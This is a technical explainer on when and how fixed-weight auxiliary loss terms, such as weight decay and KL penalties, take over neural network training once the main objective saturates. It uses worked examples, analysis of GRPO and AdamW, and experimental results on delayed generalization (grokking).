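# How fixed-weight auxiliary losses take over training when the main objective saturates

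## Weighted sums of losses and what it means for one term to take over

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour, so as to lower a loss: a single figure for how badly the model is doing. At each step the training program computes the gradient of the loss, which is its slope with respect to every parameter, and moves the parameters a little way downhill. Very often the loss is a sum. One part measures what people want the model to learn, such as recognizing images or answering maths questions correctly. Other parts discourage large parameters, say, or long answers, or drift from an earlier version of the model. With one such extra part the sum is

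$$L = M + \lambda A$$

Here M is the main objective, A is an auxiliary term, and the coefficient λ is A's weight. If the main objective is a reward to maximize, M is the negative of that reward. Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, observed that people usually hold λ constant, although an auxiliary task can help early in training and hurt later.

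The influence of A on training can grow even when λ is constant, because parameter updates depend on the gradients of both terms, and the gradient of M tends to shrink as the model gets good at the main task. M is saturated when it is nearly satisfied and its gradient is close to zero. The gradient of λA may not have changed at all by then, so a term that was negligible for most of the run can come to determine most of the direction of the updates. The takeover is the point at which this begins.

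Anyone who runs such training or has to judge a finished model needs to know what the run was optimizing after saturation, and whether anyone chose that. A takeover is harmless if the auxiliary term has little left to change. It can also be intended, as when a designer adds a tiny length penalty so that training picks the shorter of two equally correct answers. A takeover is worrying when somebody tuned λ on the first thousand steps and then let the run go on for fifty thousand.

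### The usual auxiliary terms

Weight decay shrinks every parameter by a small fraction at each step. In plain gradient descent, this is the same as adding a penalty on the sum of the squared parameters. The amount of shrinkage depends on how large the parameters are, not on how well the model fits the data.

The other common terms come mostly from reinforcement learning, where a language model (the "policy") writes answers, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For each sampled answer, the policy gradient finds the direction of parameter change that would make the answer more probable and multiplies it by the answer's advantage, which is how much better the answer scored than the average answer to the same prompt. Answers with a negative advantage become less probable.

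Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a policy-gradient method that estimates the average from the samples themselves. As Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it, the program draws a group of G answers to one prompt, scores them $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and gives answer i the group-normalized advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

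which then applies to every token of that answer. (The hat distinguishes it from the auxiliary term A.)

A KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from a reference policy, a frozen model that is usually the one training started from. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge. Standard GRPO adds this penalty to the loss, while older methods subtract it from the reward. According to Lambert, many recent reasoning runs drop it, and Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used open-source implementation, gives β = 0 as the default. With that default, the KL penalty cannot take over training, but any other term in the sum still can.

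An entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading its probability over several possible next tokens, which keeps the model trying different answers. Since it is a bonus, it enters L with a minus sign.

### Shares of the loss, the gradient and the update

A coefficient such as λ = 0.01 does not by itself determine how strong an auxiliary term is. *Learning Sign Language Recognition under Label Noise* (2026) compared several auxiliary losses at equal λ and found that the effective pressure they exerted differed more than tenfold. One common remedy is to scale λ by the size of the losses at the start of training. *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision* (2026) computes both losses on a single batch in a freshly initialized network, sets λ to their ratio times a chosen multiplier, and then holds it fixed. Multipliers from 1 to 16 worked about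 equally well there, so crude calibration can be good enough. However, this method calibrates λ by loss value at initialization, when the main objective is furthest from saturation.

The value of a loss term can be a very poor guide to its influence on training, as a one-parameter example shows. Let the main loss be $M = 1 + (w-1)^2$, where the constant 1 is error that no model could remove. Let the auxiliary term be $A = w^2$, with weight λ = 0.01. Training starts at w = 10, and w decreases from there.

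| w | M | λA | λA as share of loss | Slope of M | Slope of λA | Gradient share of λA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82 | 1 | 1.2% | 18 | 0.2 | 1.1% |
| 1.001 | 1.000001 | 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.002 | 0.02 | 91% |
| 0.990 | 1.0001 | 0.0098 | 1.0% | −0.0198 | 0.0198 | 50% |

The gradient share in the last column is the size of one term's weighted gradient divided by the sum of the sizes for all terms. The auxiliary term never rises above 2% of the total loss, but it supplies nine tenths of the gradient in the second row, so the loss values alone don't show how much it influences training.

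The parameter then moves on to 0.990, where the two slopes cancel, and stops 1% short of its best value. Now add a second parameter v that does not affect M, and let $A = w^2 + v^2$. Nothing opposes the penalty on v, so v shrinks to zero. A direction like v, along which the main objective does not change, is called a flat direction. Large networks have a great many directions that are flat or nearly so, and a takeover can move a model a long way along them without visibly changing M.

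Gradient share also measures the size of the gradients but not their direction. Du and colleagues illustrate this with a main loss $M = (\theta - 10)^2$ and an auxiliary loss $A = \theta^2$. At θ = −20, both terms push θ upward, so the auxiliary term speeds up progress on the main task. At θ = 5, they push in opposite directions, and with λ = 1 they cancel exactly. A large auxiliary share therefore harms the main task only if the two gradients conflict.

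The mismatch between loss and gradient can also run the other way. In a forum thread titled *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, a user worried that a GRPO run was learning nothing, because its loss was about 0.00002. Another user replied that β times the KL divergence, 0.04 × 0.00055, came to almost exactly that figure, so the KL penalty made up nearly all of the loss value. Yet the gradient norm ranged from 0.06 to 0.12, so the parameters were changing.

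This happens because advantages within a group sum to zero. When the program takes one update per batch, the reward part of the loss is therefore zero whatever the model is learning. The reward part still has a gradient, though. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) shows that for pass/fail rewards, following this gradient increases $2\arcsin\sqrt{\rho}$, which rises with the success rate ρ. The thread does not split the gradient norm by term, but the rewards presumably supplied nearly all of it, because a divergence that small means the policy had barely moved from its reference, and a KL penalty has almost no slope there.

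The optimizer is the rule that turns the gradient into a change in the parameters. Plain gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a learning rate, so each loss term has the same share of the update as it has of the gradient. Adam, the usual choice for large models, divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size. In the table, the total slope falls about 800-fold between the first row and the second. Plain gradient descent would slow down by the same factor. Adam, once its running estimate had caught up, would still take steps of roughly the old length, but now mostly in the direction of the penalty.

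Weight decay has to be tracked separately. Defazio (2025) writes out the updates for Adam and AdamW in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*. In the original Adam, the division applies to weight decay along with everything else. In AdamW, which has largely replaced it, weight decay skips the division and acts on the parameters directly. Because it never appears in the gradient, its share of the gradient is always zero, however large its share of the update.

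A fading main gradient is not enough to establish that weight decay has taken over, because the effect depends on the optimizer. Suppose the main gradient shrinks evenly by a factor of 100. Under plain gradient descent, the main step shrinks with it and weight decay takes over. Under AdamW, the main step largely recovers its length, and the balance with weight decay may barely change, at least until the gradient is mostly noise or falls near the small constant that keeps Adam from dividing by zero.

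A coefficient can also be too large from the first step, which is a different problem from takeover. Mixture-of-experts models send each token to a few of many subnetworks, and a load-balancing loss penalizes overuse of some of them. *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control* (2026) raised the coefficient of this loss from 0.01 to 0.8 while continuing to pretrain one such model. The measure of imbalance fell from 4.43 to 0.60, but accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU also fell, from 0.49 to 0.42. This kind of competition between the two terms does not require the main objective to saturate first.

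### How a main gradient fades

The standard loss for classifiers and language models is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. The size of its gradient with respect to the model's raw score for that answer is one minus that probability, so it falls from 0.1 at 90% to 0.001 at 99.9%. Examples therefore contribute less to the gradient as the model fits them better, though their contribution never reaches exactly zero.

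In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) analysed linear classifiers trained without an auxiliary term on data that a straight boundary can separate perfectly. Gradient descent keeps changing the classifier after it classifies every training example correctly, moving it extremely slowly toward the boundary with the widest margin to the nearest examples. They offer this as one reason it can help to keep training after the errors reach zero. So a cross-entropy loss that looks flat still favours some solutions over others, but weakly enough that a small fixed penalty could override it.

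A hinge loss penalizes an example only until the correct class outscores the others by a set margin. After that, the example's loss and gradient are both exactly zero, so the total hinge loss shrinks as more examples pass the margin.

GRPO behaves more like the hinge. If a prompt has eight answers, each scored 1 or 0, and four are correct, every advantage is +1 or −1. With seven correct, the correct answers get +0.38 each and the wrong one gets −2.65, so there is still plenty of signal. With all eight correct, each score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves a lemma that if all the rewards in a group are equal, the reward part has no gradient, which leaves only the KL penalty, if there is one. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) derives, under a simplifying approximation, that the signal is strongest at a success rate of one half. Across a batch, the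 main gradient weakens as more prompts have answers that all score the same.

The reward gradient is zero when all eight answers in a group are wrong, just as it is when all eight are right, so a vanishing gradient is poor evidence of success. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) documents a case where it signaled failure. The model had gone through 5.8 epochs of fine-tuning before GRPO. Between steps 50 and 200, its average reward variance within groups fell from 0.085 to 0.020 (the maximum for pass/fail scores is 0.25), and its pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten answers is right, collapsed. The paper calls this result "gradient death".

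A nearly solved task can still have a larger gradient than the tasks trained alongside it. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on three kinds of maths problem in equal proportion. Within each task, the gradient shrank as the reward rose. But simple arithmetic, on which the model ended up above 99% accuracy, had squared gradient norms up to 33 times those of the harder tasks, even though it improved least in the second half of training. None of the explanations they tested, including reward, advantage and answer length, accounted for the difference. High accuracy therefore predicts that a task's gradient has fallen from its own earlier level, but is little help in judging whether it is now smaller than another term's.

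Fixed-weight auxiliary losses are less likely to take over during pretraining on fresh text. The model sees most documents only once, and no model could predict every next token because a sentence can continue in many reasonable ways. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates from public models to an irreducible loss of about 0.593 bits per byte in its test setting, where its best reference model, Kimi-K2-Base, reached 0.638. That leaves little room for improvement, but the loss is still far from zero, and individual batches still produce sizeable gradients. Defazio similarly contrasts older image benchmarks such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, where gradients often shrank almost to zero, with single-pass language-model training, where noise keeps them larger. In his own run with a 120-million-parameter model, the gradient norm more than doubled toward the end,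 which he attributes to weight decay interacting with the falling learning rate.

Noise gives only weak protection, though, because it points in a different direction with each batch and partly averages out. A fixed penalty pushes the same way every time, so over thousands of steps it can have more effect than its share of any single gradient suggests. The protection also depends on fresh text. A model that passes many times over a small dataset can fit it almost completely, and its cross-entropy gradient then shrinks as any other loss's would.

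## Estimating in advance when the fixed term will matter

A rough forecast needs one quantity, the ratio of the weighted auxiliary gradient to the main gradient:

$$r = \frac{\lambda \lVert \nabla A \rVert}{\lVert \nabla M \rVert}$$

The double bars stand for the length of a gradient over all parameters. With a single auxiliary term, that term's gradient share is r/(1 + r), so r = 1 means a share of one half. The procedure is to compute r early in the run, estimate how its numerator and denominator will change, and find the step at which r reaches one.

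The numerator is usually easier to estimate than the denominator. A squared-parameter penalty has a gradient proportional to the parameters, which rarely change size abruptly. A KL penalty has a gradient that starts near zero and grows as the policy moves away from its reference. For the denominator, much of a single batch's gradient is noise that cancels over later steps, so it is better to average the gradient over many batches before taking its norm. Extrapolating a falling curve can also give a badly wrong estimate, because the gradient norm can rise late in training, as it did in Defazio's language-model run.

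Two losses simple enough to solve by hand show how strongly the forecast depends on the way the main gradient fades.

### A main gradient that shrinks with the error

Return to the pair of losses from Du and colleagues, $M = (\theta - 10)^2$ and $A = \theta^2$. The slopes are 2(θ − 10) and 2θ, so

$$r = \frac{\lambda |\theta|}{|\theta - 10|}$$

Let λ = 0.1 and start at θ = −20, where the two terms agree and r is only 0.07. The ratio drops to zero at θ = 0, where the penalty has no slope, and from then on the two terms oppose each other. At θ = 5 the ratio is 0.1, at θ = 9 it is 0.9, and it reaches one at

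$$\theta = \frac{10}{1+\lambda} \approx 9.09$$

where the slopes cancel and training stops with a main loss of 0.83. The auxiliary share never went above one half. Nothing took over in this run; the penalty just stopped it short.

If the run starts at θ = 20 instead, the penalty does take over. Both terms push θ down, and r passes one at θ = 10/(1 − λ) ≈ 11.1. At θ = 10 the main slope is zero, so the penalty alone carries θ past the main loss's optimum. The main slope then reverses, and the run settles at 9.09 as before. The loss 1 + (w − 1)² behaved the same way when w came down from 10. So the final model can be identical whether or not the auxiliary term supplied most of the gradient at some point in training.

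Once training settles, the remaining main loss is (10λ/(1 + λ))², or roughly 100λ² when λ is small. Cutting λ from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers it about 84-fold, to 0.0098. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (2023) derives the same scaling in a less artificial setting, where a linear model with weak weight decay settles at a training loss proportional to the square of the decay coefficient. So when the main loss is bowl-shaped around its optimum, lowering the coefficient is a very effective way to reduce the loss that remains.

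### A main gradient that fades exponentially

Cross-entropy has no such bowl when the model can fit the data perfectly. The smallest version has one parameter w, which is also the margin by which the right answer's raw score exceeds the wrong one's:

$$L = \log(1 + e^{-w}) + \frac{\lambda}{2} w^2$$

The main loss pushes w up with a slope of size 1/(1 + e^w), which for large w falls like e^(−w). The penalty pushes it down with slope λw. They balance where

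$$\frac{1}{1+e^{w}} = \lambda w$$

No formula in elementary functions solves this for w, but you can find it with a few guesses on a calculator. Here are both examples at three coefficients. The step counts are for plain gradient descent on the main loss alone, with a learning rate of 0.01, starting from θ = −20 and w = 0. With the penalty on, a run slows as it nears its resting point, so these counts only roughly estimate when it arrives.

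| λ | θ at rest | Main loss left, (θ − 10)² | Steps | w at rest | Probability of right answer | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.09 | 0.83 | 173 | 1.63 | 84% | 580 |
| 0.01 | 9.90 | 0.0098 | 283 | 3.36 | 97% | 3,100 |
| 0.001 | 9.99 | 0.0001 | 396 | 5.25 | 99.5% | 19,400 |

A tenfold smaller coefficient moves the logistic balance only from 3.36 to 5.25. Taking logarithms of the balance condition shows why: for small λ it becomes w ≈ ln(1/λ) − ln w, so each further factor of ten adds a little less than ln 10, or 2.3. Somebody who finds a penalty holding down the margin and cuts λ tenfold in response will get a modest change for it. (The main loss itself does fall, from 0.034 to 0.005, so whether the change counts as modest depends on whether one cares about the margin or the loss.)

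In the quadratic example, the smaller coefficient moves the resting point ten times closer to the target but delays the balance by only about 110 steps. In the logistic example, it barely moves the balance point but makes it take six times as long to reach. Soudry and colleagues show that, on perfectly separable data without a penalty, the parameters of a linear classifier grow like ln t and the loss falls like 1/t, where t can stand for the learning rate times the number of steps. In the one-parameter case, the main gradient also falls like 1/t, so r is roughly λ t ln t and reaches one when t ln t = 1/λ. For λ = 0.001, that gives t ≈ 190, or 19,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01.

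The logarithm also appears in models with many parameters. *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2023) studies linear classifiers with an exponential loss and a squared penalty. It proves that as λ goes to zero, the solution is approximately ln(1/λ) times a fixed vector, the one that separates the classes with the widest margin. The error grows only like ln ln(1/λ), which corresponds to the ln w above. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) uses the same balance condition, with the main slope averaged over a dataset, and also finds that the solution grows without limit as λ vanishes. *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2026) proves a counterpart for the direction of the solution in deep networks where multiplying every parameter by the same factor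 multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor.

In *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) report a measurement from training a small transformer with AdamW to add numbers modulo 31. Under AdamW, the gradient and weight decay can't balance until the gradient is comparable to ε, the small constant in Adam's denominator. They calculate that weight decay then acts like an ordinary squared penalty with coefficient ελ, and that the margin should stop growing near ln(1/ε).

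With λ = 1 and ε set to 10⁻⁸, 10⁻¹² and 10⁻¹⁶, the predicted margins are 18.4, 27.6 and 36.8. The networks settled at 17.9, 27.4 and 36.8, so each ten-thousandfold reduction in ε raised the margin by about 9.5. Without weight decay, the margins kept rising past the predicted values, as expected if the plateau is a balance that depends on weight decay. Putting λ alone into the logistic formula therefore gives an answer that is far too low under AdamW.

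### Balance and sole control

At an ordinary resting point, the total gradient is zero, so λ∇A and ∇M must be equal in size and opposite in direction. The auxiliary term's gradient share is therefore exactly one half, and accounts that describe the term as dominant at the end of training, as many do, are wrong about such points. *Reconstructing Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Traffic Flow Modeling* (2025) has a short proof that no small step from such a point lowers both losses. A share that climbs to 50% and stays there indicates that the run has come to rest, and the useful thing to know is how far it is from the main optimum.

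The auxiliary term decides alone in two situations: along flat directions, and wherever the main gradient is exactly zero.

In least squares, the flatter the main loss is along a direction, the more a fixed penalty shrinks the solution in that direction. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, write ridge regression, which is least squares with a squared-parameter penalty, as a separate shrinkage in each direction. If the main loss has curvature s along a direction, the penalized solution keeps a fraction s/(s + λ) of the unpenalized one. Du and colleagues' 10/(1 + λ) is the case s = 1. With λ = 0.01, the solution keeps 99% of its unpenalized value along a direction of curvature 1, half at curvature 0.01, 1% at curvature 0.0001, and none where the loss is perfectly flat.

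The main loss is a poor guide to how far the penalty has shrunk the solution in each direction. Suppose the unpenalized solution has length 1 along each direction. Shrinking it by 1% where the curvature is 1 raises the main loss by about 0.00005, as does shrinking it by 99% where the curvature is 0.0001. The ratio r adds all these directions together, so it can be near one, which suggests a balance, even when the penalty almost completely determines the solution along many weakly constrained directions. Where a model has separable parts, such as layers, computing r for each part takes little computation and partly solves this problem.

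The main slope can be exactly zero when the main loss switches off past a threshold. One example is the hinge loss M = max(0, 1 − w) with the penalty (λ/2)w², where λ = 0.01 and w starts at 3. The main slope is zero there, so the penalty acts alone and shrinks w for about 11,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. When w falls just below 1, the main slope returns at full strength, a hundred times that of the penalty, and w then hovers around 1. With λ = 0.001, w would settle at the same place but take ten times as long to get there. Lowering the coefficient of a penalty that already acts alone therefore only delays the result, unless training ends before w settles.

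Rounding can put the logistic loss in this state, even though its gradient never reaches zero in exact arithmetic. Barron and colleagues show that standard cross-entropy code adds e^(−m) to 1, where m is the margin, and that the sum rounds to 1 once the margin is large enough. The gradient on the right answer's score is then exactly zero. This happens past a margin of 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic and past 5.5 in the 16-bit format bf16. At a margin of 5.5, the model gives the right answer a probability of only about 99.6%.

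The gradients on the wrong answers' scores aren't rounded to zero, so the main objective's gradient doesn't vanish completely. But once every example in a batch is past the limit, the parameter gradients nearly disappear and weight decay slowly shrinks the parameters. Eventually a few examples fall back under the limit and their gradients return. By then Adam's running estimate of gradient size has decayed, so Adam takes a very large step and the loss spikes.

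Comparing the balance point with the 32-bit limit could have predicted this. With the usual ε = 10⁻⁸, the balance point is at a margin of 18.4, beyond the limit, so the run hits the limit first. With ε = 10⁻⁷, it is at 16.1, below the limit, and training settles without spikes. In the modular-addition runs at ε = 10⁻⁸, standard 32-bit code averaged 94% test accuracy, compared with 100% for a corrected version. Barron and colleagues add that margins this extreme are uncommon in large-scale training, so the problem mainly affects small models that pass over the same data many times.

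### Cases in which no takeover is likely

If one setting of the parameters minimizes both losses, the two gradients vanish together and the auxiliary term has nowhere else to take the model. Milanesio, Ingrosso and Osella (2026), in *An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning*, analysed a case built to have this property. A student network learns two outputs from noisy labels, and a single teacher network generates the labels for both. The coefficient leaves the optimum where it was, but it still affects how widely the student jitters around it. For a linear network with a small learning rate, the main task's error is

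$$\epsilon = \epsilon_0 \left(1 - \rho^2\, \frac{\lambda(1-\lambda)}{1+\lambda}\right)$$

where ε₀ is the error without the auxiliary task and ρ is the correlation between the two tasks' output weights. The best coefficient is √2 − 1, about 0.41, whatever the correlation, and for fully correlated tasks it removes 17% of the error. At λ = 1 the benefit is gone. At λ = 2 the error is 67% higher than without the auxiliary task. A shared minimizer therefore rules out a wrong destination, though a large coefficient can still do harm.

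It is harder to say whether real tasks share a minimizer. Evron and colleagues argue that when a network has far more parameters than it needs, there is often some setting of those parameters that fits all the tasks. But Du and colleagues found interference even between closely related tasks. They trained a small network to classify handwritten digits, with rotated copies of the digits as an equally weighted auxiliary task. Without rotation the two tasks are identical, and the error was 2.19% with the auxiliary task and 2.14% without it, a difference well within the spread between runs. With a rotation of 135 degrees, the error was 2.50% with the auxiliary task and 2.11% without it.

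A fixed weight fails more clearly when the auxiliary loss trains an agent to imitate an imperfect teacher. An agent trained to play Breakout with a fixed penalty for departing from a half-trained teacher learned quickly, then levelled off far below an agent trained on the reward alone. The teacher's policy minimizes the penalty but isn't the best way to play the game. The paper's own method therefore switches the penalty off once its gradient stops agreeing with that of the main objective.

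The auxiliary term can also saturate first. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025) describes a regularizer that favours solutions around which the loss curves only gently. Its gradient contains a factor for the uncertainty of the model's predictions. Cross-entropy training quickly reduces that uncertainty, so the regularizer loses nearly all its influence. Whether r rises or falls depends on which gradient fades faster. If the main gradient falls like e^(−w) and the auxiliary one like e^(−2w), r falls, and the auxiliary term matters most at the start.

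Finally, training may end before the main objective stops improving, or soon after. Even if r has reached one by then, a weak penalty takes time to move the parameters. Ali and colleagues compared ridge regression with plain least squares stopped early. They found that stopping at time t (again the learning rate times the number of steps) restricts the solution about as much as a penalty with λ = 1/t. They proved that at this setting the early-stopped solution's expected squared error is never more than 1.69 times that of ridge. A penalty thus adds little until t approaches 1/λ, which takes 100,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.001 and λ = 0.01. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) derives the same timescale for a much wider class of losses. When weight decay is small, the slow drift along the flat directions begins at about t = 1/λ.

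The wait is longer under AdamW than under plain gradient descent. In *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on arithmetic tasks and measured how fast the parameters shrank after the networks had fitted their training examples. The parameters of a one-layer transformer shrank at about a quarter of the rate that plain gradient descent with weight decay would give. The researchers calibrated their formula on one setting and used it to predict the delay before the networks generalized in 26 other runs. The average error was 18%, over delays that varied 41-fold.

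Their theory for plain gradient descent compares the main gradient with ηλ‖θ‖, where η is the learning rate. The comparison should be with λ‖θ‖, which is hundreds of times larger at typical learning rates, because η multiplies both parts of the update and cancels. As they acknowledge, the condition fails under AdamW anyway, so they measured how fast the parameters shrank instead of deriving it. Across their four architectures, the parameters shrank roughly 2.7 to 5.7 times more slowly than the plain rate, so a forecast for a new architecture needs its own short calibration run.

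## Where the model goes once the main loss is flat: weight decay and delayed generalization

The estimates above cover when weight decay starts to move a model along flat directions, but not where it takes the model. There is a theorem about the latter for one broad class of losses.

In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir analyse gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the learning rate goes to zero. The loss is a main loss M plus the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖², so the parameters w follow

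$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\nabla M(w) - \lambda w$$

They prove that for small λ, training splits into two phases. Over any fixed stretch of time, the path approaches the one that training without weight decay would take, and that path ends at some minimizer $w_\infty$. In an overparameterized model this minimizer is usually one of a connected set, all with the same main loss. The second phase takes place at times of order 1/λ. With time measured in those units, s = λt, the path approaches the solution of

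$$\frac{dw}{ds} = -P(w)\,w, \qquad w(0) = w_\infty$$

where P(w) projects onto the flat directions at w. Weight decay pulls the parameters straight toward zero. The main loss cancels whatever part of that pull would leave the set of minimizers, and P(w) keeps the rest. The model therefore slides along the set in whichever direction shrinks the weights fastest, until no small move along the set would shrink them further. That endpoint can be a local minimum of the norm and need not be the smallest-norm solution overall.

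The model's endpoint depends on the order in which λ goes to zero and training time t goes to infinity. If λ goes to zero first, the penalty has no effect and the model ends at $w_\infty$. If t goes to infinity first, the drift finishes however small λ is. The two endpoints agree only if $w_\infty$ is already where the drift would end. Along a straight flat direction, for example, weight decay multiplies the starting value by $e^{-\lambda t}$, which tends to one as λ shrinks at fixed t and to zero as t grows at fixed λ. The amount of decay depends on the product λt, so any positive λ matters if training runs long enough.

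The theorem assumes that M is smooth and that the run without weight decay settles at a finite point. The minimizers around that point must form a smooth surface, and the loss must curve upward at some minimum rate in every direction off the surface. Requiring a finite endpoint excludes classifiers that can separate their training data perfectly under cross-entropy, because their parameters grow without limit when there is no weight decay. The theorem also concerns gradient flow, not AdamW, so it explains many of the experiments below only by analogy. It is purely a result about optimization and doesn't guarantee that the model with smaller weights predicts better.

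### A model with three weights

*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) illustrates the same two phases with a model small enough to solve by hand. The model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3$ and trains on a single example, in which all three inputs are 1 and the answer is 3. Any weights that sum to 3 fit the example. Of these, only (1, 1, 1) adds any three numbers correctly, and it also has the smallest norm.

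Let the main loss be ½(w₁ + w₂ + w₃ − 3)², with λ = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.1. Each step multiplies the error in the sum by about 1 − 0.1 × 3.01 ≈ 0.70, so the error shrinks on a scale of about three steps. Differences between the weights don't affect the main loss, so only the penalty acts on them. It multiplies them by 1 − 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.999 at each step, so they shrink on a scale of 1,000 steps. The run below starts at (3, −1, −2), and the error on new inputs is calculated for inputs that are independent standard normal numbers.

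| Step | Weights | Main loss | Mean squared error on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, −1, −2) | 4.5 | 17 |
| 20 | (3.94, 0.02, −0.96) | 0.00008 | 13.5 |
| 1,000 | (2.10, 0.63, 0.26) | 0.00005 | 1.9 |
| 3,000 | (1.15, 0.95, 0.90) | 0.00005 | 0.035 |
| 5,000 | (1.02, 0.99, 0.98) | 0.00005 | 0.0007 |

Anyone watching only the main loss would have stopped this run at step 20, when the model was still nearly useless on new inputs.

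The main gradient persists during the drift. At step 100 it still makes up 31% of the gradient by size, but all of that cancels the part of the penalty that would pull the sum further below 3, so the net movement comes from the penalty alone. Musat proves a general version of this for networks trained with squared error. Close to the set of zero-loss solutions, the gradient of the main loss becomes perpendicular to the set, so it doesn't affect movement along the set.

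Weight decay helps in this example because the smallest weights that fit the training example happen to be the correct ones. Suppose the rule had instead been "three times the first number", with correct weights (3, 0, 0). The training example would be the same, and weight decay would still move the model to (1, 1, 1), even if it had started at (3, 0, 0).

### How long the drift takes

Each step of weight decay multiplies a flat component by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay coefficient. As a rule of thumb, the drift takes about 1/(ηλ) steps, after which 37% of the component remains. With η = 3 × 10⁻⁴ and λ = 0.1, this is about 33,000 steps, and getting down to 5% takes about 100,000. If the learning rate varies, the component reaches 37% when the sum of ηλ over the steps reaches one. A cosine schedule that falls from its peak to zero accumulates half as much as a constant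 rate at that peak would over the same number of steps.

The convention for λ matters too. Musat writes the penalty as λ‖w‖², without the ½, which doubles the rate of drift.

Momentum can make the weight-decay drift ten or more times faster, depending on how the decay is applied. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, solves the case of a linear model trained by gradient descent with momentum β. If weight decay acts directly on the parameters, the drift takes 1/(ηλ) steps. If the penalty is part of the loss, the momentum buffer accumulates its gradient too, and the drift takes (1 − β)/(ηλ) steps, a tenth as many at β = 0.9. In a test model with β = 0.95, the measured rates were 0.0001 per step with direct decay and 0.0021 with the penalty in the loss, as the formulas predict.

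Kim also distinguishes two kinds of flat direction. In a test model with 60 parameters and eight training examples, eight directions affected the fit to those examples. Another 12 left every training prediction unchanged but altered predictions on new inputs, and the remaining 40 changed no predictions. Weight decay shrinks all 52 flat components at the same rate, so a falling weight norm is poor evidence that the model's behaviour is changing.

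The picture of a drift along a surface doesn't hold for networks with normalization layers, which most large networks have. These layers make a layer's output independent of the overall scale of its weights, so shrinking the weights always lowers the penalty without changing the main loss, and the combined loss has no minimum. Li, Wang and Yu (2022), in *Fast Mixing of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Normalization and Weight Decay*, show that slow progress still continues. Under assumptions about the gradient noise, the direction of the weights settles into an equilibrium in roughly 1/(ηλ) steps, and the noise helps drive the movement. In their image-classification example, training and test accuracy both levelled off within 100 passes over the data, but the later they cut the learning rate, the better the resulting model was.

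### Delayed generalization in experiments

Grokking is a rise in test accuracy long after training accuracy is perfect. According to *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, the term comes from a 2022 paper by Power and colleagues, who trained a small transformer with weight decay on modular addition, the task of finding the remainder of a + b after division by a fixed number p.

In the experiment closest to the theorem, a regression, Boursier and his co-authors generated a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 and trained a model to reproduce half of its entries, with λ = 0.001. The training loss was near zero by time 1 (100 steps), but the model's predictions for the hidden entries were badly wrong, and its matrix had many large singular values. All but three of those values began to decay around time 100, and by time 10,000 the model had recovered the true matrix.

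Kim trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 17, using 158 of the 289 possible sums and unusually large initial weights. Training accuracy was perfect by about step 400. Test accuracy reached 50% near step 7,000 and 90% near step 10,500. The momentum formula gives a timescale of 1,667 steps for this run, so reaching 90% took about six timescales. These figures come from a single run, but in a sweep over 27 settings, the time to 90% grew almost exactly in proportion to (1 − β)/(ηλ) among the runs that reached it.

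Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) give the fullest set of numbers for AdamW in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*. They trained a one-layer transformer on half of all sums modulo 97, with η = 0.001 and ten runs for each λ.

| λ | 1/(ηλ) | Runs that generalized | Mean steps to 99% test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100,000 | 0 of 10 | none within 15,000 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 |
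| 0.3 | 3,300 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 |
| 2 | 500 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 |
| 5 | 200 | 0 of 10 | none |

The rule of thumb works well between λ = 0.1 and λ = 1. The total rises only sixfold as λ falls tenfold, mostly because the networks take several hundred steps to fit the training set whatever λ is.

The paper takes the failures at λ = 0.01 as a sign that the penalty was too weak to produce grokking. But those runs ended at 15,000 steps, and the expected timescale was 100,000, so they can't show whether grokking would have occurred later. The problem at λ = 5 is real, since none of the runs generalized. Plain gradient descent had trouble even at λ = 1, where weight decay shrank the parameters almost to zero before the network learned anything.

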